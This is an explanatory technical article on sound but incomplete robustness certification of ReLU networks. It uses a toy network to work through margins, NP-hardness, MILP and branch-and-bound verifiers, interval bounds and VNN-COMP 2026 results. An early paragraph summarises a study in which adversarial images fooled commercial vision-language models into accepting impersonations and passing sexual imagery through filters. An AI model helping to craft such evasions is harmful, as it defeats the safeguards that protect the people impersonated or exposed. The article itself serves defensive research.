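# Sound but incomplete certification of neural networks: why certifiers refuse robust inputs and restrict the architecture

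## Local robustness and what a certificate says

Robustness certification aims to prove that no small change to a given input can alter the label a neural network assigns to it. The field grew out of the discovery in the early 2010s that an attacker can take a correctly classified image, shift its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and make the network mislabel it, often with high confidence. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In the best-known illustration, adding faint computed noise to a photograph of a panda makes a classifier label it "gibbon".

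Current commercial systems have the same weakness. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used publicly available image encoders to alter images, then submitted them to models that answer questions about pictures, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. The attack techniques were about a decade old, and success rates ranged from 22% to 100% in hundreds of attempts to pass one person off as another or get sexual imagery past a filter. Certifiers deal with far smaller networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper on training networks for certification, uses a seven-layer image classifier to match other work in the field.

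### Scores, margins and a network small enough to check by hand

A classifier of this kind computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. The margin is the predicted class's score minus the next-highest score. The label stays the same as long as the margin stays positive. The decision boundary is the set of points where the margin is zero and two classes tie.

The network computes the scores from the input through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum z through a nonlinear function. In most of the certification literature that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. If zᵢ is the list of outputs of layer i, the next layer computes ReLU(Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ), where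 Wᵢ is a matrix of weights and bᵢ a list of constants. The last layer omits the ReLU, and its outputs are the class scores. This is a layered feedforward network, meaning that each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, describes it as a common model in the field.

A network with one input number x and two hidden units is enough to show most of what happens in certification:

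- h1 = ReLU(x)
- h2 = ReLU(2x − 1)
- score of class A = 1 + h1
- score of class B = h2

The score of A minus the score of B is m = 1 + h1 − h2. The network outputs A when m is positive and B when m is negative. The unit h1 switches on at x = 0 and h2 at x = 0.5, which divides the line into three stretches.

| Input | h1 | h2 | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | x | 0 | 1 + x |
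| x ≥ 0.5 | x | 2x − 1 | 2 − x |

The margin of A therefore stays at 1, rises to 1.5 at x = 0.5, and then falls steadily to zero at x = 2. This point is the only decision boundary, and the network predicts A to its left and B to its right.

### Distance and local robustness

A change counts as small if its size is at most ε, the perturbation budget that the analysis allows the attacker. The ε-ball around an input is the set of all points within distance ε of it. The two most common measures of distance are the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the l2 norm, which is straight-line distance. For an input of two numbers, the l-infinity ball is a square and the l2 ball is a disc.

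The choice of norm matters a good deal for images. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels per image, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. An l-infinity budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.1, which can move the image by 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 in the l2 norm. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) uses an l2 budget of 1.58 on MNIST. That budget rules out a change of 2.8 but allows the attacker to turn two black pixels fully white, which the l-infinity budget forbids. Guarantees convert poorly between norms. An l2 guarantee at 1.58 covers every l-infinity change only up to 1.58/28, or about 0.056. The usual l-infinity budgets, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* also adopts, are 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One 255th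 is a single step on the brightness scale of an ordinary digital image.

A network F is locally robust at an input x, for a budget ε, when

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The formula compares the network's predictions only with each other and does not use the true label of x. Li and colleagues define robustness using the true label, so under their definition a misclassified input is never robust. They also restate the question as a minimisation problem, the form most certifiers use, in which the goal is to find the smallest margin anywhere in the ball. If that margin is positive, no other class can score higher within the ball, so the input is locally robust.

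For the input 0 in the small network, the ball is the interval from −ε to ε. (The two norms agree because there is only one input number.) The smallest margin in this interval is 1 for budgets up to 1 and 2 − ε for larger ones. It is positive whenever ε is below 2, so the input 0 is locally robust for those budgets. The margin at an input is a poor guide to its distance from the boundary. The margin is larger at x = 0.5 than at 0 (1.5 against 1), but the boundary is closer (1.5 away instead of 2).

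A network cannot be locally robust at every point unless it gives every input the same label. As Leino and colleagues note, any other network has inputs arbitrarily close to its decision boundary. In this example, 1.99 is one such input. The hope is that real images lie farther from the boundary.

### Attacks and proofs

Attacking a network can show that it is not robust, but a failed attack does not prove that it is. A common attack computes the slope of the margin at the input and moves every coordinate by the full budget in the direction that lowers the margin. Suppose the input to the small network is 0.25 and ε is 2. The slope there is +1, so the attack steps left to −1.75, where the margin is 1 and the label is still A. Taking many small steps also fails, because they stop when they reach the flat stretch at 0. The input is not robust, because 2.25 is also within the budget, and there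 m is −0.25 and the label is B. An attack that starts from a random point of the ball succeeds if it starts to the right of 0.5, which it does about 44% of the time. Five such starts would all miss in about 6% of trials.

The same thing happens in published work. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examines a CIFAR-10 defence whose inventors had reported 48.4% accuracy under attack. Tripling the step size in their own attack code lowered this to 26%. Running the attack for 250 steps lowered it to 10%, repeating it three times per image lowered it to 7%, and a different attack, also with repeats, lowered it to zero. The problem persists even though testing has improved. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-examines a defence whose inventors had claimed 72% on CIFAR-10 after testing it against AutoAttack, a standard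 set of strong attacks. An attack adapted to that defence lowered its accuracy to 11%.

An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the attack is too weak. Attacks can therefore show that adversarial examples exist but not that there are none, as Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) point out in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*.

Given a network, an input and ε, a certifier either issues a certificate, which is a proof of local robustness, or refuses. A refusal does not by itself show that the input is vulnerable. A finite computation can prove robustness for infinitely many points. In the small network, for input 0 and ε = 1.5, the margin consists of three straight pieces over the interval from −1.5 to 1.5, so its minimum must lie at an end of the interval or at a corner. The values at −1.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.5 are 1, 1, 1.5 and 0.5.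 All are positive, so no attack within this budget, known or unknown, can succeed.

In *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) set out to end what they called the arms race between attacks and defences. Their certificate was among the first that took little enough computation to use during training. They computed an upper bound on how far a wrong class's score could exceed the right one's anywhere in the ball, rather than searching for a damaging point. If that bound is negative for every wrong class, no point in the ball changes the label. Their network, which had one hidden layer of 500 units, misclassified 4.2% of unaltered MNIST test images, and they certified that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise its test error above 35%.

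That 35% is an upper bound on the worst-case error, which may be lower. The strongest attack the three ran on the network caused an error of 15 to 16%, which is a lower bound. Roughly a fifth of the test images fall between the two bounds, because the attack failed to break them and the certifier failed to certify them. A better attack might break some of these images, while others may be robust but have a bound too loose to prove it. Li and colleagues describe attacks and certifiers as approaching the true robustness from opposite sides, attacks from above and certifiers from below.

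The size of this gap depends on the certifier. When Raghunathan and colleagues applied a rival method to the same network, the upper bound on error was 99%, which guarantees almost nothing. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018) reports a smaller difference. On one MNIST network, its method certified an error of at most 20%, while a method that other researchers developed at about the same time certified at most 30%. A certified figure therefore depends on both the network and the certifier, and low certified accuracy may be due to either.

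### Scoring a test set and checking each input

Lorenz and colleagues distinguish between offline and online use of a certifier. Offline, the certifier runs on a set of held-out examples before deployment and produces a score. Online, it runs on each input as it arrives.

The usual offline score is certified accuracy: the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and the certifier certifies at a given ε. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call it verified robust accuracy and write it as

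(1/n) Σᵢ 1[F(xᵢ) = yᵢ and C(xᵢ) = 1],

where yᵢ is the true label, C(xᵢ) is 1 if the certifier issues a certificate, and the bracket counts 1 when both conditions hold. The 35% ceiling on error corresponds to a certified accuracy of 65%.

Both conditions are necessary. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a classifier that predicts the same class everywhere gets a certificate for every input but is useless. A less extreme example is a test set of four inputs to the small network, −1, 0.5, 1.8 and 3, all with true label A, at ε = 0.5. The network classifies the first three correctly. A perfect certifier would certify −1, 0.5 and 3, but not 1.8, which is only 0.2 from the boundary. Accuracy and the share of certified inputs are both three in four, but certified accuracy is only two in four because the input 3 is certified but misclassified.

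Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy over a distribution of inputs is a lower bound on the network's accuracy against any attacker who stays within ε. The proof assumes that inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart and that the true label does not change within ε of an input. Both assumptions seem reasonable for perturbations that a person can hardly see. A test set gives only a statistical estimate of certified accuracy over the distribution, and Lorenz and colleagues stress that the estimate holds in deployment only if the inputs there come from the same distribution as the test set, a condition that an attacker has a strong incentive to violate.

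Online certification avoids that dependence, because each guarantee concerns the input at hand. The system returns the label only if the certifier issues a certificate. Otherwise, it withholds the prediction and has to fall back on something else. The certifier must therefore be fast enough for the application. The method of *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, which is acceptable for a research benchmark but far too slow for a camera in a car.

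Researchers disagree about what an online certificate proves. Lorenz and colleagues write that it can guarantee that nobody manipulated the input. This is too strong, since an attacker may have altered the input without changing its label. Mangal and colleagues claim more carefully that a certified input has the same label as the unaltered original if the attacker stayed within ε. Cullen and colleagues object that adversarial examples can also be certified, so a certificate cannot distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones.

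The small network shows how both can be right. Suppose the certifier uses ε = 1 and an attacker adds 1.5 to the input 1.6, which has label A. The result, 3.1, has label B and lies 1.1 from the boundary, so the certifier correctly certifies it, and the system returns the attacker's label with a valid proof. If the attacker had changed the input by at most 1, they could have reached only 2.6, which is 0.6 from the boundary and so cannot be certified at ε = 1. The dispute is therefore about whether the system's operator has grounds to believe that attackers will stay within the budget, which the certifier cannot check. Cullen and colleagues add that a budget in one of the usual norms is unlikely to cover an attacker who rotates or shifts the picture.

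## Soundness, completeness and the cost of having both

A certifier can make two kinds of mistake. It can certify an input whose label an attacker could change, or it can refuse an input that is locally robust. A sound certifier never makes the first mistake, and a complete certifier never makes the second. If C(x) = 1 stands for a certificate and C(x) = 0 for a refusal, the two definitions are converses of each other:

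- Sound: if C(x) = 1, then F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.
- Complete: if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then C(x) = 1.

Each statement has to hold for every input, every budget and every network that the certifier accepts, so a single exception breaks it. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Certificate | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Input is locally robust | Correct certificate | False refusal |
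| Input is not locally robust | False certificate | Correct refusal |

A sound certifier leaves the bottom left cell empty, and a complete one leaves the top right cell empty.

Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve alone. A certifier that refuses every input is sound because it never issues a false certificate, and one that accepts every input is complete, but both are useless. On the earlier test set of −1, 0.5, 1.8 and 3 at ε = 0.5, where every input except 1.8 is locally robust, the first certifier makes three false refusals and the second issues one false certificate.

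A better sound certifier for the small network could check whether either hidden unit switches on or off inside the ball. If neither does, the margin is a straight line there, so checking its values at the two ends is enough. If either does, the certifier refuses. It certifies −1 and 3 and correctly refuses 1.8, but it also refuses 0.5, because h2 switches on there. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) mentions earlier work on real networks that was similarly limited to regions so small that no ReLU switches.

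An attack can also act as a certifier if it issues a certificate whenever it fails to change the label. This certifier is complete, because no attack can succeed at a robust input, but it is unsound. At input 0.25 with ε = 2, the attack that steps left fails, and the resulting certificate is false. SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 neural network verification competition, works roughly like this. It samples points, searches for the extremes of the output, and reports that a property holds if those extremes do not violate it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its developer's description, which calls the tool's proofs "high-confidence but unsound". On two benchmarks, SobolBox gave the expected answer every time. On a third, it found ten counterexamples where the leading tools found twelve, and the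 organisers penalised two of its answers.

### Three verdicts

A certifier can refuse an input because it has found a counterexample or because it could not decide. Most verification tools therefore return one of three verdicts. "Proven" means that the property holds everywhere in the region. "Counterexample found" comes with a specific input that violates the property. "Unknown" covers everything else, including running out of time or memory. Competition files label these verdicts unsat, sat and unknown, because each file states the conditions for a counterexample and the tool determines whether any input satisfies them.

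For the small network at input 0, the correct verdict is "proven" for ε = 1.5 and "counterexample found" for ε = 2.5 (x = 2.5 is one). A certifier can answer "unknown" in both cases and still be sound. Only the first "unknown" is a false refusal, but an operator cannot tell the two cases apart from the answer alone.

The verification literature sometimes defines soundness and completeness in terms of both definite verdicts, "sat" and "unsat". Katz and colleagues call a standard algorithm for linear constraints sound if every verdict it reaches is correct, and complete if some sequence of its steps always leads to a verdict. They consider separately whether the program is certain to find such a sequence and stop.

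### Bounding the number of false refusals

Counting false refusals directly requires knowing which inputs are robust, and if a fast method could tell, nobody would need the incomplete certifier. A test set still gives a limit on their number. Let the true robust accuracy be the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and that are locally robust. If the certifier is sound, then

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

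These are the same two limits as in Raghunathan and colleagues' MNIST example, but for accuracy instead of error. The first inequality can fail if the certifier is unsound. The second holds even if the attack is weak, though a weak attack gives a looser upper limit.

Suppose a network labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly. A sound certifier certifies 600 of those 800, and an attack fails to change the label of 700. The true robust accuracy is then between 60% and 70%. The certifier refuses the other 200 correctly labelled images. The attack finds adversarial examples for 100 of these, so those refusals are correct. The other 100 images may or may not be robust, so between 0 and 100 of the refusals are false. If all 100 are robust, the certifier misses one in seven of the 700 robust images. It may also falsely refuse some of the 200 mislabelled images, but the 60% and 70% figures count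 only correctly labelled ones.

A stronger attack or a tighter certifier can narrow the gap. If the attack left only 650 survivors, the limit would fall to 50 without any change to the certifier. Certifying 30 more images would show that those 30 refusals had been false. The most direct approach is to run a complete verifier on just the 100 undecided images.

### Why exact answers are costly

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Here a solution is a counterexample, which can be checked by running the network on it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and if one NP-complete problem had such an algorithm, every problem in NP would.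 Most computer scientists believe that this is impossible, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

The standard way to prove such a result is to translate a problem known to be hard into the new one. Here that problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a list of clauses. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", as in "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". One of the competition's benchmarks, SAT ReLU, encodes random 3-SAT formulas as networks, with constructions inspired by those of Katz and colleagues. The translation can work roughly as follows.

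Let each variable be an input coordinate between 0 and 1, with 0 for false and 1 for true. These inputs form the l-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around the point whose coordinates are all 0.5. For each clause, add a hidden unit that is positive when the clause fails. For the clause above, the unit is

ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃) = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃).

On true-or-false inputs, it equals 1 when the clause fails and 0 otherwise. The clause fails only when x₂ is true and the other two variables are false.

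The attacker could still choose values such as 0.5, so each variable needs a penalty for lying strictly between 0 and 1. The small network's hidden units provide one through the difference ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, with a peak of 0.5 at x = 0.5.

Now let the score of class A be the sum of all the clause units and all the penalties, and let the score of class B be 0. The margin is positive at the centre and never negative in the ball. It reaches zero only at a point where every coordinate is 0 or 1 and every clause holds, which is a satisfying assignment. If a tie counts as a change of label, the centre is locally robust exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment. A certifier that was sound, complete and always finished in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, a sound certifier for general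 ReLU networks that always finishes in polynomial time must be incomplete.

The result concerns the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. The SAT ReLU benchmark has 100 formulas with up to 100 variables each, and four tools in the 2026 competition solved all of them. Katz and colleagues expected this in 2017, noting that solvers for other NP-complete problems often perform reasonably in practice.

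An obvious response to the hardness result is to accept an approximate answer. Let r₀ be the distance from the input to the nearest point with a different label, and let r be the largest radius that a certifier can guarantee. The ratio r₀/r measures how far the guaranteed radius falls short of the true distance. In the small network r₀ is 2 at input 0, so a certifier that could guarantee only 0.5 would have a ratio of 4. A fast certifier whose ratio never exceeded 2 would still refuse some robust inputs, but only at budgets above half the true distance.

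Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved that even much weaker guarantees are computationally hard, at least for the l1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all coordinates. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for every network with n neurons, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2. The proof is a reduction from set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the given sets as possible, which was already known to have the same limit on approximation. Under a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, they also rule out algorithms whose running time is only slightly worse than polynomial.

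The theorem does not cover the l-infinity and l2 norms, which most certification work uses, and it again concerns the worst case. In the same paper, Weng and colleagues tested their two fast certifiers on networks small enough to compute the exact distance. The exact distance was two to three times the certified one, and the fast methods ran more than 10,000 times faster than the exact computation. These ratios are far better than the theorem's limit for large networks, but the theorem means that nobody can guarantee them for every network.

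### Where the computing time goes

The difficulty comes from the fact that each ReLU can be on or off. Weng and colleagues sort the neurons into those that stay on throughout the ball, those that stay off, and unstable neurons, which can be in either state. A neuron is unstable when l < 0 < u, where l and u are the lowest and highest values its sum can take in the ball.

Once every unstable neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function, and a linear program, which minimises a linear expression under linear constraints, can quickly find its smallest margin. But k unstable neurons have up to 2ᵏ patterns of on and off, and for k = 300 that number has 91 digits.

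In the small network at input 0, the number of unstable neurons depends on the budget ε. For ε = 0.4, the sum entering h1 ranges from −0.4 to 0.4, so h1 is unstable, while the sum entering h2 never exceeds −0.2, so h2 is always off. For ε = 1.5, both neurons are unstable, which gives four patterns, but only three can occur. The fourth, with h1 off and h2 on, would require x to be at most 0 and at least 0.5. Much of the speed of complete verifiers comes from discarding such impossible patterns, and patterns that cannot contain a counterexample, without examining each one individually.

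The number of unstable neurons also depends on how the network implements its function. The competition's Relusplitter benchmark contains networks that were rewritten to turn stable neurons into unstable ones. The rewritten networks compute the same functions as the originals but are harder to verify.

### How complete verifiers search

Katz and colleagues based their verifier, Reluplex, on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). An SMT solver combines a search over yes-or-no choices with a procedure for reasoning about numbers. The simplest approach is to encode every ReLU as a choice between on and off, but the solver may then have to work through 2ⁿ cases for n ReLUs. Katz and colleagues report that this worst case also occurs in practice.

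Reluplex postpones choosing whether each ReLU is on or off. It extends the simplex method, which starts from a trial assignment of values and repairs violated linear constraints one at a time. Reluplex gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function. If repairs do not remove the mismatch, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off.

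In a simplified run on the small network, the verifier searches for an x between −1.5 and 1.5 at which the margin 1 + h1 − h2 is zero or less. It starts at x = 0 with both units at 0, where the margin is 1. Raising h2 to 1 repairs the margin, but h2 = 1 requires x = 1. At x = 1, h1 must also be 1, which makes the margin positive again. The next round of repairs raises h2 to 2, x to 1.5 and h1 to 1.5, but the margin is still 0.5. Another round would need x = 1.75, which is outside the ball, so the verifier splits on h2. If h2 is off, the margin is at least 1. If h2 is on, x is at least 0.5, so h1 is also on and the margin is 2 − x. A counterexample would then need x to be at least 2, which is also outside the ball. Neither case allows a counterexample, so the verifier returns "proven".

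Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu. Each network had 300 ReLUs, while earlier tools designed for neural networks could handle only 10 to 20 hidden units in a single layer. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. According to Weng and colleagues, Reluplex could still take a few hours for a single input to a network of this size.

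A second family of verifiers turns the question into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a variable a, equal to 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. For a neuron with sum z between l and u and output h, the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

When a = 0, the first and third constraints force h to be 0, and the second requires z to be at most 0. When a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z, and the first requires z to be at least 0. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly, and a general-purpose solver can search for the smallest margin. Allowing fractional values of a turns the problem into an ordinary linear program, which is much faster to solve but no longer exact.

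Most of the leading tools now use branch and bound. The verifier first quickly computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If the bound is positive, the input is robust and the verifier stops. Otherwise it splits the problem, computes a bound for each part, and keeps splitting any that remain undecided. A split may fix one ReLU as on or off, or cut the input region in two.

For the small network at input 0 and ε = 1.5, a crude first bound treats h1 and h2 as if they could vary independently. The lowest value of h1 is 0 and the highest value of h2 is 2, so the margin is at least 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, which does not prove robustness. Splitting on h2 gives a margin of at least 1 when h2 is off and a margin of 2 − x, which is at least 0.5, when it is on. Both margins are positive, so these two cases prove the input robust without checking all four on/off combinations of h1 and h2. A certifier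 that stopped after the first bound would have refused this robust input.

Tools combine these methods. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, runs branch and bound on a graphics processor and switches to mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, adds a technique from SMT solvers. When a combination of on and off choices leads to a contradiction, NeuralSAT records the reason and skips other combinations that would fail in the same way. NNV first looks for counterexamples by simulation, then tries increasingly precise approximations, and uses exact analysis only if they fail.

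### What a time limit does to completeness

A complete verifier eventually gives the right answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description of PyRAT by its developers, who call the tool complete for ReLU networks "given enough time". An operator who stops a complete verifier before it finishes gets the verdict "unknown", which is a false refusal if the input is robust. Under a time limit, any method that can run longer than the limit is therefore incomplete.

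The effect is visible on safeNLP, a competition benchmark that checks whether small networks classify a sentence the same way after rewording. Each network has 128 hidden ReLUs, and each of the 1,080 properties covers a box of points in a 30-dimensional space. Two tools settled every property within the 20-second limit, showing that 418 hold and 662 have counterexamples. PyRAT found counterexamples for 660 of the 662, but it proved only 387 of the 418 true properties, leaving 31 false refusals even though its method is complete.

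Larger networks need longer time limits. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, using 10,000 test images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (about 5%) ended without an answer, and those alone would take about 35 days if run one after another. Ladner and colleagues list the results for each network, including two that share a dataset, CIFAR-10, and a perturbation budget of 2/255, but differ in the width of their layers.

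| Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Certified or timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The last column, the sum of the two before it, is the highest true robust accuracy compatible with the results. True robust accuracy is therefore between 66 and 73% for the standard network and between 60 and 75% for the wide one. Because these ranges overlap, the wide network may be more robust even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower.

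Kaulen then built a competition benchmark from 60 of these images. α,β-CROWN had settled 42 of them within 1,000 seconds and timed out on the other 18, which Kaulen included deliberately. In the competition, where the limit averaged six minutes per image, α,β-CROWN settled 38.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. Research groups propose benchmarks, which are sets of related instances. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Many of the properties concern local robustness, while others concern aircraft control, power grids or database systems. The networks have from a few hundred to 138 million parameters. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 3,618 instances, with 3,373 in the regular track and 245 in an extended track of benchmarks that fewer participants had voted for. The organisers ran all the tools themselves on rented machines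 of equal cost.

A correct proof or a correct counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. An unknown verdict, a crash or a timeout earns nothing. Guessing whether a property holds raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 150 times in 160, or about 94% of the time. The rules therefore penalise an unsound answer far more than an incomplete one. Within each benchmark, the organisers scale the points so that the best tool scores 100. NeuralSAT answered 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances correctly, but 86 penalties brought its total for that benchmark to −3,270 points, which counts as zero.

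The correct answer to most instances is unknown in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, which the organisers run through the network. A claimed proof therefore counts as correct unless another tool refutes it. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT was credited with proving all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN, in second place, proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also incurred ten penalties on other benchmarks, so its 200 proofs are weaker evidence than they appear.

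On the regular track, the results for the four best tools and for SuperSimple, an intentionally basic one, were:

| Tool | Place | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% | 14 |

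A penalty may be for a false answer or for a missing or invalid counterexample. α,β-CROWN also solved all 245 instances of the extended track, which brings its total to 3,409 of 3,618, or 94.2%. Of the 209 instances it left unsolved, 77 involve vision transformers and 113 come from four sets of image classifiers.

These percentages depend heavily on which instances people submit. Designers often remove easy cases, and they set time limits so that a benchmark finishes in about six hours. The ACAS Xu networks are a better measure of progress. The original verification of their properties in 2017 took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them.

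### What incomplete bounds miss

SuperSimple comes close to a controlled test of incompleteness. Kaulen wrote it as a baseline to measure how much simple methods can achieve. It runs a standard attack and, if that fails, computes lower bounds on the margin with the same family of methods that α,β-CROWN uses, once in basic form and once with some tuning. If the bounds prove the property, it reports a proof. Otherwise it reports "unknown", without ever splitting the problem into cases.

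The attack accounts for little of the difference between the two tools. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The 27% figure makes SuperSimple's bounds look weaker than they are. SuperSimple solved nothing on eight of the 24 regular benchmarks, including one where seven other tools solved every instance, so it probably failed to run on some of them. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks also exclude images that the basic form of the bounds can certify. Without these ten benchmarks, SuperSimple produced 544 proofs, about 41% of α,β-CROWN's 1,341.

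On some benchmarks, α,β-CROWN settled every instance, which shows how many properties are true, provided that its proofs are sound. The true properties that SuperSimple left unproved on these benchmarks are its false refusals.

| Benchmark | Properties that hold | SuperSimple's proofs | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | 121 | 120 | 1 (1%) |
| Sheared handwritten digits | 64 | 53 | 11 (17%) |
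| ACAS Xu | 139 | 54 | 85 (61%) |
| safeNLP | 418 | 161 | 257 (61%) |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 59 | 14 | 45 (76%) |

SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics processor, so some of these refusals may be timeouts rather than loose bounds. On safeNLP, though, the networks are tiny, and SuperSimple's attack found all 662 counterexamples. The 257 properties for which it returned "unknown" were therefore all true, and an operator who took that verdict as a sign of danger would have been wrong each time. On ACAS Xu, nine of its 94 unknowns did have counterexamples.

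## How fast certifiers bound a network, and what the bounds lose

A certifier that never splits the problem into cases decides each input using a single lower bound on the margin over the whole ε-ball. To compute this bound quickly, it replaces the set of neuron-value combinations that inputs in the ball produce with a relaxation. The relaxation is a simpler set that contains all of those combinations and usually others that no input in the ball produces. The certifier then finds the smallest margin in the relaxation and uses it as the lower bound.

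The relaxation contains all the true combinations, so its smallest margin cannot be higher than the smallest true margin. If this bound is positive, the margin is positive everywhere in the ball and the input is locally robust. If the bound is negative, the ball may contain an adversarial example, but the worst combination in the relaxation may also be one the network cannot produce. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fast and Complete* that a negative bound therefore supports no conclusion.

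The small network at input 0 shows how much each relaxation loses. For budgets ε between 1 and 2, the true smallest margin is 2 − ε, as before, so a method whose bound reaches zero before ε = 2 falsely refuses the input at some budgets.

### Intervals

The simplest relaxation gives each neuron a lowest and a highest value and treats the neurons as independent. Interval bound propagation computes these values layer by layer, starting from the intervals that the attacker's budget allows for each input coordinate. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each layer's intervals by a list of centres μ and a list of radii r. A linear step with weights W and constants b turns them into

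new μ = Wμ + b, new r = |W|r,

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. The ReLU step is even simpler. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the two ends of an interval gives the two ends of the new one.

At ε = 1.25, x lies between −1.25 and 1.25. The sum entering h1 has the same range, and the sum entering h2, 2x − 1, runs from −3.5 to 1.5. After the ReLUs, h1 lies between 0 and 1.25 and h2 between 0 and 1.5. The margin 1 + h1 − h2 is therefore at least 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5. For any budget ε between 1 and 2, the lower bound is 2 − 2ε, so intervals certify input 0 only for budgets below 1, half the true limit.

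The bound of −0.5 comes from combining h1 = 0 with h2 = 1.5. But h1 is 0 only when x is at most 0, and h2 is 1.5 only when x is 1.25, so no input produces both values. Interval bounds include this combination because they don't account for both neurons depending on the same x.

A certifier can avoid one loss of this kind by bounding the margin directly instead of bounding the two scores separately and subtracting. Gowal and colleagues do this by merging the subtraction into the last layer's weights. In an example network from *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), one score is a + b + 1 and the other is b, where a and b are hidden neurons, a is at least 0 and b lies between 0 and 2. Bounded separately, the first score is at least 1 and the second at most 2, which gives a margin of at least −1. Subtracting first cancels b and leaves a + 1, which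 is at least 1. In the small network, merging changes nothing because the two scores share no hidden unit.

Interval propagation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so it is the fastest method here, but its bounds are usually the loosest. Li and colleagues report that it gives trivial bounds on ordinary networks but can work well on networks trained specifically for it (discussed in a later section).

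### Zonotopes

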